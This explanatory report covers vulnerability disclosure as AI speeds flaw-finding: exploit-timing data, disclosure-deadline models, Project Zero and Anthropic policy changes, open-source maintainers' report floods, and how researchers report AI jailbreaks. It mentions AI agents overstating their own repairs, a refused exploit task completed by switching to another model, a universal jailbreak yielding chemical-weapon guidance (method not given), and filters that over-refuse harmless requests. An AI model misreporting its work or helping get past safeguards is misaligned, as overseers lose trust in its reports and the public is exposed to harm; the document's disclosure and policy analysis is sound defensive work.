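| Mandiant | Mean days from patch to first observed attack | 63 in 2018–2019, 5 in 2023, an estimated −7 in 2025 |
| VulnCheck | Share exploited by the day of disclosure | Flat |
| CISA's catalogue | Median days from CVE record to listing as exploited, if listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| Public collections of exploit code | Median days from CVE record to first public exploit | 1 to 2 from 2020 to 2025, and 5 in 2026 |

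Mandiant's figures and CISA's can both be right. Mandiant measures time to exploitation from the patch's release and reports the mean, which a few long-running zero-day attacks can lower sharply. For example, if attackers exploit four vulnerabilities three days after their patches and a fifth 60 days before its patch, the median is three days but the mean is about minus ten. Most of the fall Mandiant reports had also happened by 2023, before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software, so it is poor evidence that AI sped up attacks.

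AI companies and research groups have better evidence of what attackers could do. Anthropic showed that Mythos Preview can study a public patch and write a browser exploit within hours, and Epoch AI used GLM 5.3 to develop attacks on six Firefox releases using only public information. These demonstrations are hard to dismiss, but the catalogues list only attacks that somebody noticed.

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the unchanged figures. Defenders may have kept up with the extra vulnerabilities, or attackers may not yet be using AI widely, at least in ways that the catalogues record. The timing is a reason for caution about the first, more comforting explanation. CISA's figures for 2026 cover only vulnerabilities published up to mid-July, and attackers could not download a model that came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits until GLM 5.3 came out in August.

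### Thirteen firms with an early start

Mosk studied what happens when AI gives some vendors a sudden advantage. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let a small group including Microsoft, Google and Apple use Mythos Preview to search their own and open-source software for vulnerabilities. Mosk compared 13 organisations in the programme with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models, over the six months before and after the launch.

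The 13 organisations disclosed about 120% more vulnerabilities, or roughly 36 extra per organisation each month, than they would have if their disclosures had followed the same trend as the Chinese firms'. A comparison with 26 large firms outside China gave an increase of about 40%, but it had to stop in May, before many more organisations gained access and before disclosures peaked. Both comparisons suggest an increase, but its size is quite uncertain.

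The surge in new findings did not slow repairs. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, Mosk's estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Like the figures from Lbath and colleagues, these estimates cover only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, most of them not yet disclosed, so there could be a growing backlog that public records would not show.

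The share of the organisations' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number exploited did not change measurably. The counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks. The share can fall when more flaws are disclosed. For example, if attackers exploit seven of 500 disclosed flaws, the share is 1.4%. If vendors then find and disclose 600 more that no attacker is using, it falls to about 0.6%, even though no attacks were prevented. Mosk attributes the fall to this kind of dilution but calls it suggestive rather than established.

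Outside researchers who had previously worked only on these organisations' software reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities in it after the launch, and more in other companies' products. This hints at rediscovery, as the organisations may have been finding bugs that outsiders would otherwise have found, although part of the decline may have begun earlier.

In Mosk's study, vendors disclosed far more, and attackers do not seem to have made much use of the additional information. This is reassuring for vendors who disclose a flaw together with its fix. But vendors usually publish a CVE record along with a patch, so the study contains little evidence about publishing before a patch exists.

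### When a fix does not hold

A fix released quickly can still be flawed. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* tested how well AI agents could attack and repair software in five private environments, some of which contained real vulnerabilities with no public fix. Using private flaws made the agents less likely to recall a published answer. Attacks scored higher than repairs in three environments and lower in the other two.

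The repairs often did not prevent further attacks. After a defending agent had stopped the original exploit, another exploit worked in 92 of 524 tests. In a separate set of contests, the attacker could read the defender's changes to the code, much as a real attacker can study a public patch. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code, although in some of these rounds the repair had broken the software. Many tests came from the same sessions, and some involved unfinished work, so these numbers are not failure rates for patches that vendors ship.

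Agents' reports on their own repairs were also unreliable. In the private environments, nine of the 12 repairs that agents reported as complete earned less than full marks.

These results differ from what AI companies report from practice. Only 0.53% of the fixes that OpenAI's Defense Factory system wrote for partner companies had to be withdrawn, according to figures that Lbath and colleagues cite. The withdrawal rate and the laboratory test measure different things. A company usually withdraws a fix when it notices a problem, and a second way into the software may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. The laboratory test checked for that second way in, under conditions that were probably harsher than most patches face.

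Because of this, a vendor's announcement of a patch is a less certain sign to the finder that publication is safe. The finder is often well placed to check whether a small variation of the exploit still works.

### Threats that have no patch

All of these measurements depend on software's unusually good records. A disclosed vulnerability usually has a vendor and a number in a public list, and often a patch release date. Voice-clone fraud has none of these, so nobody can calculate how long it takes to fix or what share of published methods criminals use. Software evidence can still suggest what to expect from another threat, but only where the reason behind a result also applies to that threat.

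The finding that disclosure pushes vendors to fix problems faster is the hardest to apply to AI risks, because many of these threats have no vendor to pressure. Even when several companies are responsible for a threat, they may be in the same position as open-source projects that receive more reports than they can handle.

The evidence on attacks is more useful, although it probably makes publication look safer than it would be without a patch. Even as attacks on a software flaw increase, the number of exposed machines usually falls because people install the update. Owners of routers and cameras often don't install updates, so those products are closer to having no patch. In Mosk's data, exploited vulnerabilities in Chinese products were mostly in such devices, and the first evidence of an attack came a median of 175 days after publication. A study covering only the first three months would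 have missed most of those attacks. If a threat has no patch, the harm could continue for as long as attackers benefit from the method.

The low rate of attacks on software may carry over better. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws likely to bring the best return. Fraudsters presumably do the same, and have little reason to adopt a newly published trick if an old one still works.

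Estimates of rediscovery in software, which measure how often two people find the same mistake in the same code, are probably too low for many threats from AI. Far more people could think of asking a chatbot to identify an anonymous interviewee, since that doesn't require examining millions of lines of code. Nobody has measured how many have tried this. Banks and police forces could record when a new kind of fraud first appears, but victims rarely know where the fraudster got the idea.

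## How long should a finding stay private?

While a vendor works on a patch, attackers may find the same flaw and use it against people who have had no warning. But publishing before the patch is ready reveals the flaw to every attacker at once. CERT/CC settled on a 45-day disclosure deadline in 2000, and 90-day deadlines later became common elsewhere. Arora, Telang and Xu worked out what the best deadline depends on in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008).

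### The deadline as an incentive

In their model, a coordinator such as CERT/CC learns of a flaw on day 0 and announces that it will publish on day *T*. The vendor then chooses the day *τ* (tau) on which to release a patch. Attackers may also find the flaw by themselves, and *F*(*t*) is the probability that they have done so by day *t*. *L*(*x*) is what users lose if attackers can use the flaw for *x* days before the patch. When the patch comes after publication, the expected loss, in a simplified form that ignores users who are slow to install it, is

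Expected loss = ∫₀ᵀ *L*(*τ* − *t*) d*F*(*t*) + [1 − *F*(*T*)] × *L*(*τ* − *T*)

The first term covers attackers who find the flaw during the private period. If they find it on day *t*, they can use it for *τ* − *t* days, and the integral adds up the losses for every possible day, weighted by how likely discovery is on that day. The second term covers the case where no attacker has found the flaw by day *T*. Attackers then learn about it from the publication and have *τ* − *T* days to use it.

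Patching quickly costs the vendor money because it has to take programmers off other work. The vendor weighs that cost against its own share of the damage from the unpatched flaw, such as lost customers, but users bear most of the damage. The vendor therefore patches later than would be best for everyone taken together.

Suppose, with invented figures, that users lose $1 million for each day attackers can use a flaw, that the vendor bears a tenth of this loss, and that finishing the patch a day sooner costs $5,000. If there is a 1.4% chance that attackers already have the flaw, another day of secrecy costs users $14,000 on average. Spending $5,000 to avoid that would be worthwhile, but the vendor's share is only $1,400, so it waits. Once the flaw is public, another day costs users $1 million and the vendor $100,000. A vendor that expects the flaw to be published will therefore start work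 early.

Arora, Telang and Xu concluded that the coordinator should set a shorter window to push the vendor to patch sooner, and that the patch will sometimes arrive on the day of the deadline. Vendors given 120 days by the Zero Day Initiative have typically taken around 100, which is consistent with this, although they may have needed that long.

A disclosure deadline works only if the vendor believes the finder will publish when it passes. If there is no patch by then, publishing will probably hurt users, so the finder is tempted to allow a few more weeks. A vendor that expects this has little reason to hurry. The finder may therefore have to publish in a case where it does harm, so that other vendors take the next deadline seriously. This makes some sense for an organisation that reports hundreds of flaws, but a researcher who will only ever report one has much less to gain from a reputation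 for firmness.

### A deadline with nobody to push

If no patch will ever come, the deadline cannot make a vendor release one sooner, and in this model publishing only gives attackers an earlier start. Early publication is then justified only if it reduces the damage in some other way. For example, users could learn of a work-around, a step that protects them without a patch, such as switching off the vulnerable feature.

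Arora, Telang and Xu found that work-arounds are a reason for a shorter window, because users can protect themselves as soon as they hear about the flaw. But work-arounds can increase total loss, since publication exposes users who cannot apply them. For example, a paper on voice cloning may help a company with a strict call-back rule but harm a pensioner who never hears about it.

A small extension of the model gives a rough test for when to publish. Suppose that publication gives every attacker the method, but work-arounds reduce the damage to a fraction *w* of what it would otherwise be. Publishing is then better when the chance that attackers already have the method is greater than *w*. If work-arounds prevent 60% of the damage, the finder should stay silent until that chance reaches 40%. If they prevent none of it, publishing is never better.

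The test assumes that one attacker with a secret method does as much damage as all the attackers who would read about it. Bilge and Dumitraş found that attacks multiplied after disclosure, which suggests otherwise, so silence is probably safer than the test implies. But the test also leaves out the benefit of bringing in people who might develop a better defence, which is often the main thing a researcher hopes for from publishing when a threat has no vendor.

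### How much a shorter window reduces the risk

If someone else is equally likely to find a flaw on any day, and the chance over a year is *p*, the chance within *n* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*/365). *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) gives a median *p* of 5.76% for a private stockpile of zero-days. The table compares this with 20%, the upper estimate by Herr, Schneier and Morris, and with 90%, a figure assumed here to show the effect of very frequent rediscovery.

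| Chance in a year | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| 90% (assumed) | 17% | 25% | 32% | 43% |

Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 prevents about one rediscovery per hundred flaws at the lowest rediscovery rate and about 26 at the highest. Someone who thinks AI has raised the rate from the low end towards the high end has a good reason to want shorter deadlines.

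The constant rate is convenient but doesn't fit the data very well. Ablon and Bogart found a median of 0.87% for 90-day periods, lower than the 1.4% in the table. But they also estimated that a quarter of the exploits would not survive more than about a year and a half, which implies an initial rate of roughly 17% a year. One possible explanation is that a stockpile contains many old flaws that have already proved hard to find.

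Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls the dataset small and potentially idiosyncratic. It also points out that the study measured how often zero-days became public, so the figures would not include a discovery by an attacker who kept quiet.

In the rival study, rediscovery came early. Schneier reports in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* that other people had found 13.9% of the Android flaws within 60 days and 20% within 90, but only a little over 21% within 120. If that pattern is common, a shorter window prevents more rediscoveries than the table suggests. Cutting the window from 90 days to 60 would have prevented about six rediscoveries for every hundred Android flaws, compared with about two in the table's 20% row. AI could make rediscovery happen even sooner, since thousands of people may use a new model to search the same code in the week the model comes out. Even a 30-day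 window would prevent few of those rediscoveries.

A shorter window also has to make the vendor patch faster. Suppose a vendor would take 60 days to patch under a 90-day deadline. The next table shows the model's estimate of how many days attackers would know about the flaw before users had a patch.

| Window | Patch arrives | Exposed days at 5.7% a year | Exposed days at 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
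| 90 days | Day 60 | 0.3 | 10.0 |
| 30 days | Day 30 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 30 days | Day 40 | 10.1 | 12.7 |
| 30 days | Day 60 | 30.1 | 32.7 |

Even at the 90% rediscovery rate, the 30-day window does better only if the patch arrives by about day 37. At 5.7%, the vendor has to deliver the patch almost on time. Whether vendors can meet a deadline therefore matters more than the exact rediscovery rate, although the rate has had most of the attention.

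For a threat with no patch, the rate matters a lot. With work-arounds that prevent 60% of the damage, the chance that attackers already have the method takes almost nine years to reach 40% at the lower rate and 81 days at the higher rate.

### Google and Anthropic shorten their windows

In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic, two of the best-known finders of software flaws, changed their disclosure deadlines within three days of each other. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, replaced negotiation with a fixed date, as Silvanovich explains in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026). Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the deadline more sharply but leaves more room for discussion.

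| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 days to patch, plus 30 for users to install it | 90 days |
| After | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest |
| If the patch is early | Publishes on the fixed date anyway | Waits 30 days after the patch before giving full technical details, previously 45 |
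| If attackers are using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |
| If a fix is unusually slow | Rare exceptions | Agrees a timeline with the vendor |

Both give rediscovery as a reason. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, and that 90 days made sense when a flaw could be expected to stay private for months. Silvanovich says that a flaw reported today puts users at much higher immediate risk than one reported a year ago. Neither gives a rate, so an outsider can't tell which row of the first table they have in mind. When Lbath and colleagues examined public records, they did not yet find faster attacks.

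Project Zero's second reason is more practical. It now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and its staff often had to contact a vendor several times to agree on whether a single bug counted as fixed. Under the new policy, that question no longer affects the disclosure date. The team will still track fixes and tell vendors when one doesn't work.

The two disagree about whether to delay publishing the details after a patch is released. Project Zero used to give users an extra 30 days to install it. Silvanovich argues that this delay no longer serves its purpose, because attackers with AI can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, and that it gives users a false sense of secrecy. Users now have five days before the details appear if the vendor patches on day 85, and 43 days if it patches on day 47. Anthropic has shortened its own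 delay but kept it, presumably because some attackers still benefit from a full explanation.

Project Zero and Anthropic also treat severity differently. Silvanovich points out that a flaw's severity affects the harm attackers can do with it but not their chance of finding it, so Project Zero has one deadline for everything. Anthropic gives serious flaws less time. In the model, Silvanovich is right about *F*, but severity also determines *L*, the loss. Hurrying a patch is worth far more effort for a flaw that lets strangers take over a server than for one that occasionally crashes a program. But a serious flaw also does the most damage if it becomes public without a patch, so Anthropic's shorter limit is riskier for those flaws. The two policies differ less in practice, because Project Zero only reports flaws of substantial severity.

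Project Zero consulted the vendors it most often reports to. Their main worry was that cutting the deadline immediately would hand unfixed flaws to attackers while the vendors were still improving their procedures. They also feared that a strict deadline would push Project Zero's bugs ahead of more serious ones reported by others, and that some vendors might decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. This last fear is the most damaging to the theory that deadlines speed up fixes, since a deadline nobody can meet exposes flaws without getting them fixed sooner. Project Zero responded by spreading the reduction over more than a year.

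Anthropic will find it harder to persuade vendors that it will enforce its deadlines, because it has high- and critical-severity reports that are more than 90 days old and still unpublished, and it is giving their maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) observes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that those flaws have already outlasted a limit three times as long as the new one. The delay was probably good for users, though. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reported an early count of more than 1,500 confirmed critical bugs, of which almost 100 had patches, and publishing the rest on time would have been reckless.

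### The PHP case

The PHP flaws patched in October 2026 show how little room there is between keeping a finding private for too long and disclosing it too soon. They let an attacker run code on WordPress and Drupal websites without logging in. According to the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces, the security company Wiz reported them on 24 August. PHP's developers acknowledged the report on 21 September and released the patch on 21 October, 58 days after Wiz reported the flaws.

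The patch would have arrived two days before a 60-day deadline. With a 30-day deadline, Wiz would have published on 23 September, two days after the developers started working on a fix. Following Anthropic's new rules might have brought an answer sooner, because Anthropic now aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply instead of 30.

Secrecy didn't last until the patch either. Willison reports that exploits had been circulating since the night before because of a leak in the disclosure process. The model doesn't account for the risk of leaks, which grows with the number of people who need to know about a flaw before the patch and with the length of the window.

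### When the fix reveals the flaw

Open-source projects have a further problem because their developers usually discuss changes in public. A proposed fix can show an attacker where to look days before users can install it. In the model, posting the fix counts as disclosing the flaw, whatever date the developers have agreed with the finder.

Willison describes what happened to Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. Within about ten minutes of the developers sharing a patch for discussion, a website began receiving probes for that type of flaw. The timing might have been a coincidence, because automated scanners try common tricks on websites all the time. He thinks it is reasonable to discuss a fix for several days and release it within two weeks.

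Madhavapeddy's own test is harder to dismiss. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that his agents found the exploit when he knew only "roughly what it was about". When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which accepted it. A safeguard on one company's model will delay an attacker about as long as it delayed Madhavapeddy.

Some maintainers have concluded that they should stop keeping such flaws secret. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wrote on Openwall (2026) that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could trivially find anything a researcher had found with a language model. According to a later Openwall message, the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used programs for looking up internet addresses seem to agree.

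Anyone who uses AI to identify a bug in the Linux kernel "must treat it as public", according to the kernel documentation's *Security bugs*. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed this rule on the Linux kernel mailing list, in *Documentation* (2026), and Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines* reports that he has since accepted the new guidelines. The developers explain that several researchers tend to report such bugs at once, often on the same day. They still ask people not to post the code that triggers the bug, and to say only that the code is available.

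This amounts to immediate disclosure with one important detail held back. It suits a project with many developers who can start on a fix the same day. But the assumption behind it is too strong for some flaws. Much of the kernel is in C, where David and Gervais's models usually failed to rediscover particular bugs. The same-day reports are good evidence about easy bugs but provide little about hard ones, which by definition are reported only once.

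Valsorda (2026) goes further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. When he led the security team for the programming language Go, he taught new members that they owed a prompt answer to anyone who reported a flaw in confidence, because the finder was giving them rare knowledge and time to act on it. Now that attackers and maintainers can both use a model to look for flaws, he thinks neither the knowledge nor the time is of much value. He adds that attackers probably have as much trouble as defenders telling real flaws from false ones, which may be giving everyone some extra time.

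*Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) defends the older practice on behalf of the software company Red Hat. It argues that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust. This argument is easier to accept for a company that can ask its contacts to keep quiet than for a project whose every change appears on a public website.

### Forty reports in a month

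Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a free program for copying files to online storage. In a comment that Willison quotes, he says the project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years, then more than 40 in a single month. About three quarters contained something that needed attention. Getting an official CVE number now takes three to four weeks, up from two or three days, and he has had to release fixes without one.

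Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he says that each report takes hours to days to assess. If the average is half a day, assessing 40 reports would take one person 20 working days, before anyone has written a fix. Many maintainers are volunteers with other jobs.

Better bug reports have not reduced maintainers' workload. The curl project stopped paying rewards for bugs in February 2026 because so many reports described functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. Such fabrications later became rare, but the number of reports stayed high, and good reports take longer to assess than bad ones. Many describe ordinary bugs that don't affect security, and some are duplicates from people who ran the same tools.

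Large open-source projects have the worst problem with AI slop, according to a Linux Foundation survey described in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). Their maintainers name burnout as their main concern. Stanley's projects already limit secrecy to 90 days, and he writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) that their processes are "bursting at the seams".

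Arora, Telang and Xu assume that a vendor could fix flaws faster by spending more but chooses not to. That is rarely true of a volunteer with 40 reports to handle. Ten finders may each give the same volunteer a reasonable 30-day deadline without knowing about the others. The vendors' fear that people will stop trying seems most likely to come true in this situation.

A finder can make the maintainers' work easier. Anthropic promises to include guidance with each report, to add a patch or mitigation where possible, and to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project a large batch. Stenberg's experience suggests that the patch is the less valuable part, because fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. The Linux kernel's developers, however, say in their documentation that a tested fix saves them a lot of time even when it turns out to be wrong, because it helps them understand the bug.

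Checking findings before sending them probably helps more. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects. That is still about 16 per project, but a maintainer can read that many. The work of sorting through the thousands moves to the finder, who has to pay people to do it. Anthropic's new deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed, and Zorz notes that Anthropic hasn't said which deadline applies to them.

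### Fixes that take longer than any deadline

Some flaws take more than a month to fix however hard the vendor works. Anthropic names flaws in software that is difficult to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and flaws in the written standards that define how programs communicate. Everyone who uses a standard must agree to change it, and then each product must be updated separately. In these cases Anthropic will work out a disclosure date with the vendor.

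Project Zero is stricter and allows an exception only if publishing would probably harm users on a very large scale and a delay would help prevent that. It has granted five exceptions in 12 years, including one for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, because nobody can redesign a chip that is already in use.

Most threats from AI resemble these cases more than an ordinary bug. But a researcher who has found a new kind of voice fraud, for example, has nobody to agree a publication date with.

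Silvanovich's advice to vendors may be more useful to such a researcher than any fixed deadline. She urges vendors to plan for a serious, unpatched flaw suddenly becoming public, since defenders won't always find such flaws first. A software company might decide in advance which features it could switch off for a week. A bank could decide now which instructions it would stop accepting by telephone, and the researcher could give it a reason to make that plan without explaining how the fraud works.

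## Where does a researcher report a flaw in an AI model?

Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it to a company, unlike someone who finds a new kind of voice fraud. Suppose a university researcher finds a jailbreak that makes chatbots from four companies answer dangerous questions about weapons, and wants it fixed before publishing a paper about it. For an ordinary software bug, the researcher would look up each company's security contact, send the details, agree on a publication date and wait for the patch. A report about an AI model can stall at any of these steps.

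### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

Before a company can fix a flaw, its engineers have to reproduce it. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can be refused on one attempt and answered in full on another. If a jailbreak works once in twenty attempts, an engineer who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it work. A useful report therefore has to include how often the jailbreak worked and on which version of the model.

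A fix may also work only most of the time. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new filter to stop a reported way around the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5. The filter blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If 1% of attempts still got through, someone who made a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what does get through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

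The new filter also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic does some of this deliberately, refusing requests that are probably innocent to leave a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A wider margin stops more jailbreaks but annoys more customers, so the company has to decide how much protection is enough. It also thinks that probably no AI model can ever resist every jailbreak. A researcher who plans to publish "after the fix" may therefore have trouble deciding when the flaw has been fixed.

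### Permission to test

To confirm the jailbreak, the researcher has to ask the chatbots for content that their developers' usage policies forbid. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out that some researchers may not feel safe reporting what they find for this reason. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, and Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release.

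The usual remedy in computer security is a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for one. A paper by Longpre and other researchers set out the idea the same year, asking developers not to take legal action against good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. Even without a legal threat, a researcher whose account is suspended halfway through a study can't finish it.

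*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports a safe harbour partly because thousands of people are willing to look for flaws, far more than any company employs or hires to do so. Outsiders also have no commercial ties to the developer.

Safe harbours have become fairly common among companies whose disclosure policies mention AI flaws, but not among AI companies in general. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws, and 67% of those offered some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the companies whose policies covered only traditional vulnerabilities. Roughly one in five of the whole sample offered one.

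Even where a safe harbour exists, it may not cover jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, which leaves it unclear whether the programmes' protections apply. HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes for companies, has a general safe harbour and a separate one for AI. Its record for Anthropic's now-closed vulnerability programme shows the general one and leaves the AI field blank. A cautious university lawyer would probably want something clearer than a blank field, even though it isn't a refusal.

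A company that offers a safe harbour can promise not to sue, but it cannot promise that prosecutors won't bring charges or that other companies won't sue. The company also needs a way to tell researchers from criminals who claim to be researchers, so proposals usually include rules on how to test.

### Finding an address

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes, and even more did not know about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Some developers have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report.

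The terms for reporting also vary. Of the 12 systems, only three let people report anonymously, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of AI companies had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind. Among companies that make their own models, the figure was 8%.

The table shows where researchers could report a jailbreak in 2026. The information on Anthropic comes from its own policies, and the rest comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account from August.

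| Company | Channel for jailbreaks | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological weapons | Bounty for accepted applicants, plus a public form as of January | Bounty hunters need consent to publish, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Open to anyone | No payment |
| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty for accepted applicants | A non-disclosure agreement covers every finding |
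| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No place to describe the method |
| Meta | None in its vulnerability programme | Jailbreaks out of scope |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | No promise of a reply |

Barton-Cooper tried the last of these in October 2025. He had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, and xAI's bounty programme directed reports about its models to a safety address. He sent screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. One unanswered email isn't enough to judge how a company treats reports in general, but a report about a chemical weapon, sent to the company's designated address, should be among the most likely to get a reply.

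Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may play a part. If a developer records a danger and somebody is later hurt, the record could help the victim's lawyers prove negligence. This motive is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence that it explains the silence, and outsiders would struggle to tell it from a shortage of staff to answer reports.

They also tried Google's channels. A user can mark an answer as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. The legal form includes a question about why the content is unlawful in the user's country and a warning that Google may take no action. Both channels are designed for complaints about a particular answer, and neither has a place for a researcher to explain a technique that produces thousands of such answers.

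In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they write that anyone outside the bounty programmes has no safe way to send a weapons jailbreak directly to a developer. If the form was still there in August, two specialists in this problem missed it, which would be fairly good evidence that these channels are hard to find.

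### What companies accept and exclude

After finding an address, the researcher has to check whether the company accepts this kind of report. Piao and colleagues counted how often policies explicitly accepted or excluded different flaws. The counts are low because few policies discuss AI flaws in any detail.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
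| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection, in which hostile text gives the model instructions | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination, in which the model makes things up | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports of flaws that threaten their customers' data or their own intellectual property, but they are much less willing to accept reports of flaws that make a model produce harmful content. Yet most of the public AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined concerned harmful content, not technical break-ins. The mismatch is striking even though the incidents come from a database that relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, and so probably over-represents failures that make good stories.

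Even companies that are more open to reports of AI flaws exclude jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues placed Google and Meta among the nine most supportive companies because both clearly described the AI flaws they wanted researchers to report.

The companies give several reasons for excluding some flaws from their disclosure programmes. Meta excludes problems that nobody can reproduce consistently, and OpenAI cites issues that it cannot fix directly. Google says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google also thinks disclosure programmes are the wrong solution because the work "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

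Google's rule about the user's own session makes sense for ordinary software, since someone who finds a way to crash only their own browser has not attacked anybody. But the rule misclassifies jailbreaks, because the user may be the attacker and the victim may be a stranger who has never used the chatbot.

The argument about long-term work is better. A bounty programme invites people to submit one wording after another, and a company could spend years blocking them without making the model any more trustworthy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5, ready within about two weeks, suggests that a determined company can at least stop a reported technique quickly. Neither point contradicts Google's view that jailbreaks in general will take much longer to fix, but a company doing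 that long-term research can still use reports of current flaws.

Software companies faced a similar problem when they opened their first bounty programmes, and governments have begun asking how much of that experience applies to AI. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have explored how to adapt vulnerability disclosure to cover methods of bypassing AI safeguards.

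### One report for several companies

The researcher now has four forms to fill in. Longpre and colleagues found that the shortest, one of OpenAI's, has seven fields, while the longest, from the security research organisation MITRE, has 53. A short form is more likely to attract reports, but it may leave out what the developer needs. Most forms ask only for the model's name, for example, but Claude comes in many versions, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface and other companies' products.

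The companies also classify flaws differently, so the right label on one form may not appear on the next. Developers don't pass reports on to each other by default. If the researcher gives up after the first form, the other three companies may never hear about the problem.

Some evidence of a flaw can be illegal to send. If a flaw makes an image generator produce sexual images of children, possessing the images as proof may be a crime, even if the finder meant well. Few of the 12 systems warn people about this.

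Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to replace the separate forms with one. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the finder answers yes to the last question, FLARE-AI provides guidance on the proper authorities and takes the report no further. The other answers determine which questions appear next. A finder must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

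FLARE-AI then produces a report that other organisations' software can read. If the finder names a model, FLARE-AI suggests sending the report to its developer and the relevant coordinators and databases. The finder chooses from these recipients, or downloads the report and sends it privately. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, which is sensible because a collection of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers.

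Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through FLARE-AI, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google advised on its design. But adoption is voluntary, and the system cannot make anyone respond to a report. Security researchers tested early versions by filing reports on flaws they had already found, which helped remove confusing terms. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

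A form that reaches dozens of organisations at once could also flood them with bad reports, as already happens to open-source maintainers. FLARE-AI's structured questions should make such reports quicker to reject, but someone still has to check each one, perhaps at every organisation that receives it.

### Who decides how serious it is

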